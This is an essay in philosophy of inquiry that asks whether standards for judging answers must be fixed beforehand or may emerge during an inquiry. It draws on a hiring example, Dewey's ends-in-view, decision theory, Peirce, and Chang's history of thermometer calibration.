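# Whether the standards for judging an inquiry can emerge during it or must be fixed beforehand

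## The question and the positions on it

People who look for an answer, whether they want a cure for a disease or a new colleague, need a standard for telling good answers from bad ones. Philosophers and scientists disagree about when that standard has to be in place. Some hold that inquirers must settle it before they see any answers, because anyone who chooses a standard afterwards can choose one that favors the answer they already like (the fixed-criteria account). Others hold that inquirers can properly form or revise part of the standard during the search, because much of what they learn along the way is what a good answer would be like (the emergent-criteria account).

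Suppose a town library advertises for a children's librarian with a degree in librarianship and five years' experience. After six interviews, the panel drops the experience requirement, adds fluency in Portuguese, and appoints a Portuguese speaker with three years' experience. Perhaps the panel learned something about the job when two applicants asked how the library reached the Portuguese families who had moved into the town and nobody on the panel had an answer. Or perhaps the panel liked this applicant within the first five minutes and then looked for a requirement that only she met.

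No one can tell which of these happened from the old and new lists of requirements alone. It would help to know whether the panel reconsidered the people it had rejected on paper for lacking five years' experience. It would help more to know whether the panel would have made the same change if the Portuguese speaker had been the applicant nobody liked, though the panel members may not be able to say.

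The suspicion of favouritism has experimental support. In three studies reported in *Constructed Criteria*, the psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants to assign male and female applicants to jobs that people associate with one sex. Participants did not see the men and women as having different strengths, but they redefined the job's requirements to match the credentials of the applicant of the preferred sex. When they committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. A check on how fairly participants read each application would therefore have missed the bias, because it entered through the criteria. The studies examine revisions that start from a preference for one group. They do not show how often real panels revise their criteria because they have learned something, and committing in advance would block those revisions too.

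### What can stay fixed and what can change

"Standard" can refer to an aim, a criterion, a measure or a verdict, and an account of inquiry may fix one of these and let another change. The *aim* is the general purpose of an inquiry, which in the library's case is a children's room that the town's families use. A *criterion* is a feature an answer must have, or have more of, to count as good, such as fluency in Portuguese. A *measure* is the procedure for deciding whether, or how far, an answer meets a criterion, such as ten minutes' conversation with a native speaker. The *verdict* is the resulting judgement on a particular candidate. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Criterion*, a glossary entry on systems theory, also distinguishes a criterion, which is detailed and specific, from an aim, which it calls an objective and treats as more general. It describes using one word for the other as a mistake.

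Each of these can change while the others stay the same. The panel might keep the language requirement but replace the conversation with a trial story hour in Portuguese, which changes only the measure. It might reverse a verdict because it had misread a certificate. Or it might decide that the town needs someone to run evening classes for adults instead. That changes the aim, and the applicants could fairly complain that they had applied for a different job.

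Criteria change in different ways. *Articulation* puts into words a criterion the judge already held, as when a panel member who has for years marked down applicants who talk over children writes "listens to children" on the form. *Specification* makes a vague criterion precise by choosing one of the meanings it allowed, as when the panel decides that "experience" includes unpaid work. *Replacement* swaps a criterion for one that conflicts with it or that it did not imply, as when the panel exchanged five years' service for Portuguese.

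A defender of fixed criteria can easily accept articulation, provided the judge was already using the criterion before anyone wrote it down. But usually only the judge can say whether this is so, and a judge who had replaced the criterion would also say "I had that in mind all along." Old notes or earlier verdicts would be better evidence than memory. Specification looks milder than replacement but can matter just as much. If one applicant wins when unpaid work counts and another wins when it does not, a panel that settles the point after the interviews has picked the winner without changing the wording of its advertisement.

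It also matters how long the criteria must stay fixed. The weaker claim is that they must be *fixed for this inquiry*, which lets a panel rewrite its requirements for the next appointment but not during this one. The much stronger claim is that some criteria are *fixed for all inquiry*, so that no future experience could give anyone a reason to alter them. Much of what people say in favour of fixed criteria supports only the weaker claim, which is also compatible with examples of standards that improved over a century. Those examples refute only the stronger claim. The distinction depends on where one inquiry ends. If the library closes the competition, advertises again with the new requirement and invites the same six people back, this could count as two inquiries or as one with a pause in it.

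### An old puzzle about recognising the answer

Plato raises this difficulty in the *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates and Meno have tried and failed to say what virtue is. Socrates admits that he does not know either and proposes that they look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he knows nothing at all about its nature, and what sort of thing he will search for. His next question matters most here: if Socrates did find it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?"

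Socrates turns this into a dilemma. A person cannot inquire about what he knows, because he has no need to, and he cannot inquire about what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about. The dilemma is tidier than Meno's question, but it leaves out how the person would recognize what he was looking for. He could know in general terms what he wanted ("the best librarian for this town") and still be unable to tell when he had found it.

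Much depends on the words "nothing at all". A note to the translation on MIT OpenCourseWare points out how strong the Greek phrase is at its first appearance in the dialogue, and connects it with the question whether knowing is all or nothing. If it is, Meno is right. But if knowing comes in degrees, an inquirer can know enough to start and to rule out some candidates without yet being able to state what the right one must be like. The library's panel was in this position. Partial knowledge lets a search begin, but it doesn't show that the criteria found later are better than the ones the inquirer began with.

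Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of the second or third century AD, exploited that gap. He devoted a large part of the second book of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* and the whole of another book to the criterion of truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*. His argument, which Montaigne revived in the sixteenth century as "the wheel", runs roughly as follows.

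1. Two people disagree about whether things are as they appear. To settle it they need a criterion, some instrument for sorting true appearances from false ones.
2. They may disagree about the criterion as well, so whoever proposes one has to prove that it is a good one.
3. Proofs can be good or bad, so they need a criterion for judging the proof.
4. If they use the criterion they were arguing about, they have gone round in a circle. If they bring in a new one, it needs a proof of its own, and so on without end.

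Sextus describes sceptics as continuing to act by following appearances, custom and the teaching of crafts. Scholars dispute whether that amounts to having beliefs. On Michael Frede's reading it does, as when an apprentice carpenter makes tables his teacher's way without holding that it is the correct way. Jonathan Barnes and Myles Burnyeat think the sceptic has no beliefs at all. On either reading, people routinely use standards without having shown them to be right.

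In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Roderick Chisholm (1982) restates the circle as two questions: (A) what do we know, and (B) how are we to decide whether we know? He compares beliefs to a pile of apples. Anyone can sort the apples because we already have a way of telling good ones from bad. With beliefs, we seem to need a method before we can sort them, but we also need some sorted beliefs before we can tell whether the method works. Chisholm finds three positions on this problem.

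The *methodist* starts with an answer to B. John Locke, for instance, held that a belief is credible only if it derives from sense experience, and used that rule to work out what people know. Chisholm objects that so broad a starting rule is arbitrary, and that, as David Hume applied it, it excluded genuine knowledge along with error, leaving a person unable to know that there are trees or houses. The *particularist* starts with an answer to A. G. E. Moore, for instance, knew that this was a hand, and would reject any philosophical theory implying that he could not know it. The *sceptic* says that neither question can be answered first, so both go unanswered. Chisholm sides with the particularists but does not claim to have refuted anyone. He holds that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", and thinks the sceptic is in no better position than the others.

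Particularists allow criteria to be worked out during an inquiry. Chisholm drafts a rule for perception: if it is evident to a person that she thinks she perceives a thing to have some property, then it is evident to her that the thing has it. He immediately finds the rule too permissive and says that it needs more and more conditions. He corrects it by comparing it with cases whose verdicts he already trusts. A particularist can therefore revise the criteria but keeps the verdicts on such cases fixed, whereas a methodist fixes the criteria and accepts whatever verdicts follow from them.

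Other philosophers have tried to keep both criteria and judgements about cases open to revision. Kevin McCain surveys their attempts in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*. Paul Moser begins from considered judgements about cases but allows that any of them may be wrong. Coherentists such as Andrew Cling, in his earlier work, and Michael DePaul start with beliefs about both cases and criteria, and adjust them until they support one another. Nicholas Rescher proposes to start with a goal and a provisional criterion, then apply the criterion. It is justified if the results serve the goal and all the pieces fit together. Robert Amico replies that Rescher has then assumed from the outset that fitting together is the mark of truth, so that criterion is never open to revision. DePaul later accepted Chisholm's view that every response begs the question. McCain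 also notes that some philosophers draw a relativist conclusion from the circle, holding that all criteria are equally rational to adopt and that which one a person has depends on her situation.

In the *Introduction* to his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel argued that every form of knowing already contains a standard, its own idea of what its object truly is, so nobody has to bring one in from outside. When the knowing fails to match that object, the idea of the object changes along with the knowing, so the test applies to the standard too. But the goal stays fixed, and it is a point where knowing and its object agree.

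The puzzle does not decide between fixed and emergent criteria, partly because ordinary inquirers never start from nothing. The library's panel, for example, has many beliefs and requirements that nobody disputes. But the puzzle still requires those who fix criteria beforehand to explain where they got them, and those who revise criteria during the inquiry to explain why the new ones are better without relying on the new ones.

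### The case for each account

The case for fixed criteria is that passing a test means little unless the candidate could have failed, and a judge who picks the criterion after seeing the candidates can make failure very unlikely. Suppose the library's six applicants are equally good, a panel could plausibly call any of ten requirements decisive, and an applicant's rank on one is independent of her rank on the others. A panel that favours one applicant for no good reason will find her in first place on at least one requirement with probability 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 per cent. If the panel had named a single requirement beforehand, her chance of coming first on it would have been one in six. Real requirements overlap, which lowers the 84 per cent figure, but the panel can also combine and reweight them, which raises it. This can happen without dishonesty, because people find reasons more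 easily for what they already want. Medical researchers guard against it by preregistering trials, recording the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before they see the data. A panel that regrets its advertised criteria can still close the competition and write a better advertisement.

The case for emergent criteria is that inquirers know least about their subject at the start, so any criteria they fix then will reflect their ignorance. If the library keeps its five-year rule, it may apply the rule impartially and still appoint somebody who cannot talk to many of the parents. Candidates also show the panel what skills are available, and it cannot ask in advance for a combination that it did not know anyone had. Starting again with better criteria works when a search is easy to repeat, but some searches take decades and some happen only once. The criteria that people fix in advance also very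 often come from earlier searches in which somebody changed their mind. The American philosopher John Dewey allowed for such changes in his account of practical reasoning, where a goal is an *end-in-view*, a target that directs action but is itself open to revision.

A defender of emergent criteria can accept the arithmetic about the six applicants, because it describes a panel free to choose any requirement on which its favourite does well. But the defender then needs to identify a check that a panel playing favourites would be likely to fail. A defender of fixed criteria doubts that such checks exist within a single inquiry, or that the people revising the criteria can apply them to themselves. Whether those doubts are justified is partly a matter of fact, and the answer may differ from one kind of inquiry to another.

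Four questions help to bring the facts out in any given case:

- What did the inquirers hold fixed?
- What changed: the aim, a criterion, a measure or only a verdict?
- Who made the change, and when, in particular before or after they had seen the candidates?
- By what check did they judge the change to be an improvement?

In the library case, most of the answers are the same whether the panel was learning or playing favourites. Either way, the panel kept its aim, replaced one criterion with another, and made the change itself after the interviews. Only the check differs. A panel that had learned something could point to the number of Portuguese-speaking children on the local school's roll and reopen the applications it had rejected for lacking the required five years, while a panel that merely liked one candidate could point to how well she met the new requirement.

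## The traveller at the ditch: Dewey's account of ends and means

A woman is walking to a lake when she comes to a deep ditch. She thinks of jumping and looks to see whether she can make it across. She also thinks of building a bridge, and looks around for a log. She finds one and, after walking up and down the bank, plans to drag it to the narrowest part of the ditch and walk across. Then she sees that the log is narrow at one end. Her balance is poor, and a fall could injure her seriously. She decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all and turns back. In another version, there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side.

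The story comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, which bases it on John Dewey's *How We Think*. The walker works out what her problem is and how to solve it at the same time. When she thinks "I need to jump across", she is both describing the problem and proposing a solution, and she looks at the width of the ditch. If she thinks "I need to build a bridge", she looks for timber instead. By the time she can describe the problem completely, she has a complete solution. She can also give up on reaching the lake, even though that goal seemed to direct the whole search.

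Dewey concluded that people form the standard for judging a course of action while they deliberate, not beforehand. He did not always put it so strongly. In a passage of *How We Think* (1910) that The Marginalian (2014) reprints, he compares a traveller who wants the most beautiful path with one who wants to reach a particular city. The two test suggestions on different principles, because "the problem fixes the end of thought". In that passage, the end comes first and determines the standard. The walker's search fits this description well until she turns back.

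### From the ditch to a theory of value

Dewey called the walker's position at the ditch a *problematic situation*. She was walking by habit until the ditch stopped her, and now she does not know what to do. In his *Logic* of 1938 he extended the idea to all inquiry, which he described in the preface as the "determination of an indeterminate situation". *Summary of previous chapters*, a set of course notes on the book, stresses that for Dewey the doubt is in the situation itself and not only in the person's mind. The walker could stop worrying by thinking of something else, but she would still be on the wrong side of the ditch.

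He also separated two things that people call valuing. To *prize* something is to hold it dear and tend to go after it, which an infant can do without thinking. To *appraise* it is to judge whether it deserves to be prized, given what it takes to get it and what it leads to. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who enjoys ice cream discovers that it gives her stomach aches. She could give it up, take pills, or switch to a lactose-free kind. She imagines each option in some detail, including whether the pills have side effects, and settles on the lactose-free ice cream. Her appraisal has given her a new goal, or end-in-view. The appraisal is also a prediction, roughly "try it, you'll like it", which she can test by eating some.

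Dewey holds that ends-in-view arise during activity and then help direct it. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) he suggests that people threw and shot things before they had anything to aim at. They noticed the results, liked some of them, and then set up targets to make the shooting more interesting. *Aims in Education*, the eighth chapter of his *Democracy and Education* (1916), describes an aim as "a mere tentative sketch" when it first emerges. Acting on it usually reveals conditions that the person had overlooked, so she adds to the aim and subtracts from it. Dewey contrasts this with an end imposed from outside the activity, which nothing that happens along the way can confirm or refute. When such an end fails, people blame the circumstances.

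Means and ends therefore determine each other's value. Dragging the log is worthwhile only as a way to reach the lake, which is itself worth reaching only if the log will do. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Dewey held that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before examining what the means require and what would follow from success. A course of action succeeds if it resolves the particular situation better than the other courses the person has tried or imagined. Even the description of the problem can change, as when a treatment fails and the doctor reconsiders the diagnosis. Dewey applied this account beyond questions of conduct. According to *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* (Eames, 1961), he regarded valuation as a "special case" of his general method of inquiry.

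### The same walk with the values held fixed

A decision theorist can tell the walker's story without changing any of her values. Suppose that the lake is worth 10 to her, that getting the log into place and crossing costs her 3, that an injury would cost her 40, and that turning back counts as 0. If *p* is the probability of an injury, the expected value of crossing is

10 − 3 − 40*p* = 7 − 40*p*

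and this is above 0 only if *p* is below 7/40, or 0.175. When she first sees the log it looks sound, and she puts *p* at 0.05. Crossing is then worth 5, so she plans to cross. On a closer look she sees the narrow end, remembers her balance and raises *p* to 0.3. Crossing is now worth −5, and she goes home. (This assumes that she gets her visit to the lake even if she is hurt. If a fall also costs her the lake, the limit drops to 0.14.) The bear goes into the sum in the same way, as another cost with a probability attached.

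Her verdict and her plan changed, but the 10, the 3 and the 40 did not. The objection is serious because someone can raise it while accepting nearly everything Dewey says about the ditch. A decision theorist agrees that insisting on the lake, however bad the crossing, would be foolish. Dewey's argument works against someone who treats reaching the lake as compulsory and reasons only about how to get there, but not against someone who assigns the lake a value and then finds that the drawbacks of crossing outweigh it.

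We could test whether the walker's values changed by later putting a footbridge with handrails over the ditch. She will use it if the lake is still worth 10 to her, but may not bother if she has come to care less about the lake. The same test would reveal whether a walker had talked herself out of wanting the lake because she could not have it. Dewey could reply that a lake she reaches by a footbridge and a lake she reaches by a narrow log are different ends-in-view, since an end includes the way of getting to it. But that makes his claim partly a matter of definition. People can drop a plan and keep the goal, so it is useful to have separate words for the two.

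A better reply for Dewey is to ask where the numbers came from. The walker may never have compared an afternoon at a lake with a broken hip before she stood on the bank. If so, she arrived at the 40 there. It still doesn't follow that she changed her mind about anything, because she may only have put into words how much she already minded the prospect of a broken hip.

### Buying a suit

Dewey's example of a man buying a suit is harder to handle this way. The man usually cares most about price and durability and very little about style, but he will wear this suit to interviews for a much better-paid job. Suppose he is choosing between two suits and marks each out of ten for cheapness, durability and style. He usually gives these qualities weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but in the shop he changes the weights to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

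| | Cheapness | Durability | Style | Total, usual weights | Total, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain suit | 8 | 9 | 3 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Elegant suit | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

The marks are the same in both totals. Only the weights have changed, and they reverse the result.

Dewey thought that deliberation always involves setting weights like these. If the man had already decided that only cheapness mattered, he would take the cheapest suit in the shop and there would be nothing to judge. Instead he compares the suits, and cannot tell how much a quality should count until he sees it combined with the suit's other qualities. If he finds that the cheap suit is made of shoddy, a cloth of reclaimed wool, its cheapness counts for less than it did before. A buyer may arrive with a model suit in mind, but Dewey expected most buyers to alter the model once they saw what the shop had.

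The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons the man might have for changing his weights, and they are not equally good evidence for Dewey. One is that he needs to make an especially good impression, which a decision theorist can easily account for. Suppose the job is worth 100 to him and the elegant suit would raise his chance of getting it from 30 to 40 per cent. The suit is then worth an extra 10, and he should buy it if its higher price and shorter life reduce its value to him by less than that. The new weight on style summarizes this calculation, and what he wants from life hasn't changed.

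Another reason is that he may need the suit only once, because his tastes will change with his income in ways he cannot foresee. Durability matters little in a suit he will not keep wearing, so this reason too is mostly a matter of fact.

The remaining reason is that he expects to care more about style once he can afford it, and wants a suit that he will still like then. This reason is harder for a decision theorist to handle. Suppose he rates the plain suit 7 and the elegant one 4 by his present tastes, but would rate them 3 and 9 by the tastes he expects to have. Let *w* be the weight he gives to his future tastes, as a share of the decision. The elegant suit then scores 4 + 5*w* and the plain one 7 − 4*w*, so he should buy the elegant suit if *w* is more than one third. He can't derive *w* from either set of tastes, because it depends on how far he should defer to his future self, which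 he may never have considered.

Perhaps he had a value for *w* all along. His past choices might show it, for instance if he has always bought furniture for the house he hoped to own rather than the flat he was living in. But if those choices fit a *w* of 0.2 as well as they fit 0.5, he had no definite value to put into words. In that case he made his standard precise only in the shop, and making it precise determined which suit he chose.

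### Whether he could have written it all down beforehand

The natural reply is that the man's list of weights was too crude. A complete utility function would give a value to every suit on every occasion, for every way his life might go, so it would already cover the interview and his future tastes. He would then have only the facts to settle in the shop.

With six qualities at five levels each and ten sorts of occasion, a function of that kind would have to cover 5⁶ × 10 = 156,250 combinations for suits alone. The man could reduce this to a few numbers by giving each quality a fixed weight and adding up, but he would have to assume that how much one quality matters never depends on another, and Dewey argued with the example of the shoddy suit that it does.

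The theory's founders knew about this difficulty. Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the modern theory of expected utility one of its standard forms, contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to choose a single policy for his entire life, covering every contingency. Savage thought this ridiculous and said that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice, people isolate a small problem and apply the theory to that. The theory gives much less guidance on how to isolate the problem, or on what to do when something they left out turns up.

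Later work on *unawareness* deals with possibilities that a person has not conceived of, rather than ones she thinks unlikely. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for how her beliefs should change when she discovers one. The events she already knew about keep their relative probabilities, so if she thought rain twice as likely as snow, she still does. In their theory her preferences among gambles on familiar outcomes also stay the same. But those preferences need not settle how good or bad a newly conceived outcome is, because they did not cover it. Their work is thus a fully worked-out theory of rational choice in which some values are missing at the start and the person has to supply them later.

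The walker's bear is probably not a case of this. She had not been thinking about bears, but if asked at home, she would have said she preferred not to meet one. The buyer's future tastes are a better candidate, since he may not know what it is like to care about clothes.

Once a choice has been made, anyone can write down a utility function that ranks it best. A defender of fixed values who produces the function only then can be suspected, as the library's panel was, of fitting the standard to the result. The claim that the values existed beforehand needs a test it could fail. The man could rank various suits for different occasions on Monday and go to the shop on Saturday. If Monday's rankings predict what he buys, he was applying values he already had. If they do not, something changed in between. He may have come to understand the job better, or a salesman may have persuaded him.

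### Whether the results can confirm a new standard

Dewey's own check on a value judgement is to act on it and see whether the results are as satisfying as predicted. This works well for the ice cream, because whether the woman gets a stomach ache does not depend on her judgement that lactose-free ice cream was best.

The test works less well for the suit, because the purchase may change the man who has to judge it. If he buys the elegant suit and gets the job, he will probably look back with the tastes that come with the job, and approve. If he buys the plain suit and stays where he is, he will approve of that choice too, because he will judge it by the tastes he has now. Each choice passes the test, so he cannot use it to decide which was better.

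Dewey saw this difficulty in other people's theories. Hedonism holds that value consists in pleasure, and he objected that a person could then improve her balance of pleasure over pain by becoming callous. A course of action that gives her pangs of sympathy at first will stop doing so if she keeps it up. He answered that people have to appraise the character a choice helps to form as well as the satisfactions it brings, and ask whether they could approve of someone with such desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, the good is what people with foresight and wide sympathies desire. This answer is sensible, but it looks like a criterion that holds from one situation to the next. Dewey resisted turning it into one because he thought that inquiry never finishes and that people keep imagining new ways to live.

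He also thought fixed ends were the real danger to honesty. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he argues that a person who wants to do something picks one consequence she likes, calls it *the* end, and refuses to look at the others. His example is the statesman who lets the welfare of his own country justify any measure. Dewey compares this to holding a finger close to the eye and concluding that it is bigger than the mountain it hides. The criticism is fair against anyone with a single end. But someone who is free to revise her ends can pick a convenient consequence just as easily, and the psychological studies of hiring found people doing much the same with job requirements. In both cases, Dewey relies on her looking at the consequences she would rather not see.

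That safeguard gives some reason to trust the walker more than the buyer. She wanted to reach the lake, and what she learned at the ditch was a reason not to. If the buyer already liked the elegant suit when he came in, his new weights favoured what he wanted, and he should have been slower to accept them.

### The regress objection

Dewey's critics have long objected that people can use a theory like his to judge only the value of means. The walker wants the lake for the sake of a rest, the rest for the sake of her health, and her health for the sake of something else. If the value of each thing depends on a further consequence, the chain never ends and nothing in it has any value. They conclude that there must be some final end that gives the other ends their value, and that practical reasoning cannot have produced it. The alternative is the view associated with David Hume, on which people's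 ends come simply from their desires and people use reason to work out how to satisfy them.

Dewey agreed that deliberation has to stop somewhere, at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear". At the ditch it stopped at the walker's fear of injury, which she did not question while she was deciding about the log. Later she might question it, wondering whether she has become timid since a fall last winter and whether a balance class would be better than a life of turning back. In doing so she would rely on other things she holds dear, such as being able to live on her own. Dewey called whatever is outside judgement in this way "invaluable", meaning that it is not subject to valuation for the time being. What is invaluable can change from one situation to another. *Educational Values*, a later chapter of *Democracy and Education*, gives the example of a well-fed man who rarely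 hears music and would choose a concert over a meal, while a starving man would choose the meal. Apart from such situations, Dewey says, food and music have no order of value.

This reply is logically sound. The regress argument shows that every deliberation must stop at some end. Its defenders want to conclude that there is a single end at which all deliberations must stop, but that does not follow, just as all walks need not end in the same place because each ends somewhere.

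The reply leaves open whether the stopping places are good ones. Dewey could not justify them by how strongly people feel about them. Jennifer Welchman describes him as attacking a myth that "our passions in some sense 'give' us values", because he thought a feeling carries no judgement until someone interprets it. But each appraisal still relies on things the person is not appraising at the time, so the problem of the criterion returns in a practical form. If the walker judges her fear by her wish for independence this year, and that wish by her fear next year, she has questioned both but may not understand either any better.

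### Richardson and Peirce on what stays constant

In *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, the philosopher Henry Richardson (1998) argues that Dewey struggled for most of his career with the role of final ends, which people pursue for their own sake, and never resolved it. He blames Dewey's philosophical prejudices against such ends. Richardson cites passages in which Dewey praises things that look very much like final ends, including growth, the cultivation of interests and "unified organization". He adds that Dewey's emphasis on context does not rule out lasting ends, because every end-in-view might be a general human good adapted to one situation.

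In an earlier book, *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Richardson argued that people can reason about such ends by specifying them, which means adding detail about what, when, how or for whom, so that whatever meets the more specific end also meets the vaguer one. They choose between rival specifications by which fits better with their other ends. The walker might start with "an afternoon outdoors that does me good". She could specify this as an afternoon by the water, or as a walk with no risk of a fall. At the ditch she learns that she cannot have both today, and she chooses the second because she wants to go on living independently.

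On this account the general end stays in place and limits how she can change the specific one. If she decides to spend the afternoon finishing her tax return, she is no longer specifying her end. Dewey's account has no such limit, because the walker can also resolve her situation by ceasing to want an afternoon outdoors. But the general end rules out little when it is as vague as "does me good". The test of fit also has a weakness, since people can make their ends agree by dropping an awkward one. If she persuaded herself that she had never much liked the outdoors, her remaining ends might fit together well.

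For Richardson, a final end orients and regulates what people do and need not be a quantity for them to maximize. He gives truth this role in inquiry, and it brings him close to Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism a generation before Dewey. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877) Peirce described doubt as an irritation and inquiry as the struggle to replace it with settled opinion. That aim never changes. What people can change is their method, and Peirce compared four:

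- **Tenacity.** A person clings to what she already believes, until she notices that other people believe something else and that their opinions may be as good as hers.
- **Authority.** A state or church decides what everyone is to believe. This lasts longer, but it cannot regulate every opinion, and some people will see that other countries and other ages believed differently.
- **Agreement with reason.** People believe what seems reasonable to them, and what seems reasonable goes in and out of fashion.
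- **Science.** People let their beliefs depend on something that their thinking does not affect.

Peirce judged all four by whether they kept opinions settled, and thought only the last could. The following year he defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end.

He also thought that scientific method corrects its own errors if people keep using it. Suppose an investigator wants to know what proportion of the beans in a very large bag are white, and the true figure is 60 per cent. A random sample of 100 beans will usually come within about ten percentage points of it, and a sample of 10,000 will usually come within about one. Her estimate tends to get better as she draws more beans, even if she doesn't know the answer or improve her method.

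Dewey took a good deal from Peirce, whom he credits in the preface to *Logic* as the only earlier writer to notice the importance of the "continuum of inquiry", in which later inquiries build on the results of earlier ones. But Dewey thought each inquiry succeeds by settling its own situation, whereas Peirce thought all inquiries can be judged by whether they are heading towards the opinion that further investigation would not overturn. Peirce can therefore call one method better than another without relying on the tastes of whoever uses it.

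How much it helps depends on how closely an inquiry resembles drawing beans. A larger sample of beans automatically gives a better estimate, but an investigator who rejects a theory does not automatically get a better one. The man with the suit is worse off still. His tastes may change because of what he buys, and then his later judgements have no fixed value to approach, whereas the proportion of white beans stays the same however many are drawn.

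## The thermometer: a standard built without a prior standard

Peirce's investigator could empty the bag and count every bean, but temperature allows no such direct check. To tell whether a thermometer reads correctly, you have to know the true temperature, and for that you need a thermometer. Yet people who began with only their sense of touch eventually built thermometers that agree to within thousandths of a degree.

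The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang traced how they did it in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) briefly summarizes the book, and NYU's lecture slides, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of its figures.

Chang calls the difficulty the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means having to do with laws). We want to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can see only another quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. We therefore need a law, X = f(Y), but we can't test the law without values of X. The problem matters in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids disagree. Suppose someone marks mercury, alcohol and water thermometers 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between evenly. According to the NYU slides, when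 the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

### From skin to steam

If a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A *thermoscope*, a tube of liquid that rises when it gets warmer but has no numbers on it, shows the same level throughout the lukewarm water. People trusted thermoscopes because the liquid rose near a fire and fell in snow, as their senses led them to expect. They then used thermoscopes to correct their senses in less obvious cases. *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac, 2019) mentions caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter although they feel the other way round. Most of what people already believed about hot and cold survived, and the thermoscope was an improvement because it gave a single reading where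 their hands had given two.

To put numbers on the tube, makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards. Proposed fixed points included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water that a hand could bear if held still. A thermoscope can rule out some candidates without a numerical scale. If its liquid stands higher in one heatwave than in another, "the greatest summer heat" is not a fixed point.

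In 1776, when the Royal Society appointed a committee on the boiling point of water, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where it lay. Air pressure explained part of the difference, so the committee specified a standard pressure. The boiling point also depended on how the water was boiled. Jean-André De Luc of Geneva, a leading authority on thermometers, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out of it. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232°C in a glass vessel and at 100.000°C in a metal one.

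Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, which worked well. In 1842 François Marcet heated water to more than 105°C before it boiled, yet the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. The scale kept roughly the same upper fixed point, but experimenters now had instructions for producing it, and those who followed them got the same reading.

They were also lucky that ordinary air is dusty. In the 1880s John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below its supposed fixed point without condensing. The steam point had looked fixed because nobody had thought of filtering the dust out of the air.

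### Choosing between liquids

Fixed points do not settle which liquid to believe between them. In 1772 De Luc tried to decide by making water of known temperature. If he mixed a mass *m*₁ of water at temperature *T*₁ with a mass *m*₂ at *T*₂, he expected the mixture to have the temperature

*T* = (*m*₁*T*₁ + *m*₂*T*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

On De Luc's scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give 40. At that point a mercury thermometer read 38.6, one filled with olive oil 37.8, one with alcohol 33.7 and one with water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

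His formula comes from setting the heat that the hot water loses equal to the heat that the cold water gains:

*m*₂*c*(*T*₂ − *T*) = *m*₁*c*(*T* − *T*₁)

Here *c* is the *specific heat* of water, the heat needed to warm a unit of it by one degree. It cancels out only if it is the same at all temperatures. If water takes 7 per cent less heat per degree above the temperature of the mixture than below it, equal amounts give 38.6, and the mercury was exactly right. If it takes 27 per cent less, they give 33.7, and De Luc should have chosen alcohol. To find out, he would have had to measure the specific heat of water at different temperatures, which requires a thermometer. Among theorists of heat, John Dalton thought the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy thought they must be colder.

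In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed no theory of heat. If thermometers of one type give true temperatures, they must at least agree with one another. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, using an air thermometer for reference.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the two |
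|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The two mercury thermometers cannot both be right at the bottom of the table, and Regnault could know this without knowing any true temperature. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. When he filled two of them with air at different densities, they stayed within about 0.3°C of each other up to 340°C. He kept the old fixed points but stopped using mercury for high temperatures.

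Regnault's criterion rests on what Chang calls the *principle of single value*, that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation. Instrument makers had always relied on this principle, so Regnault was closer to articulating an existing standard than to replacing one. A defender of fixed criteria can fairly point out that nobody in this history gave it up. But the principle can only rule thermometers out. Air thermometers could agree with each other and all be wrong by the same amount, like rulers cut from the same faulty template. Varying the density of the air makes such a shared error less likely, because an error that depended on density would have made the readings differ. However, a thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas read nearly 3°C lower than the air thermometer at 320°C, and comparing air thermometers with each other could not show which gas was right.

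### Kelvin's definition and its successor

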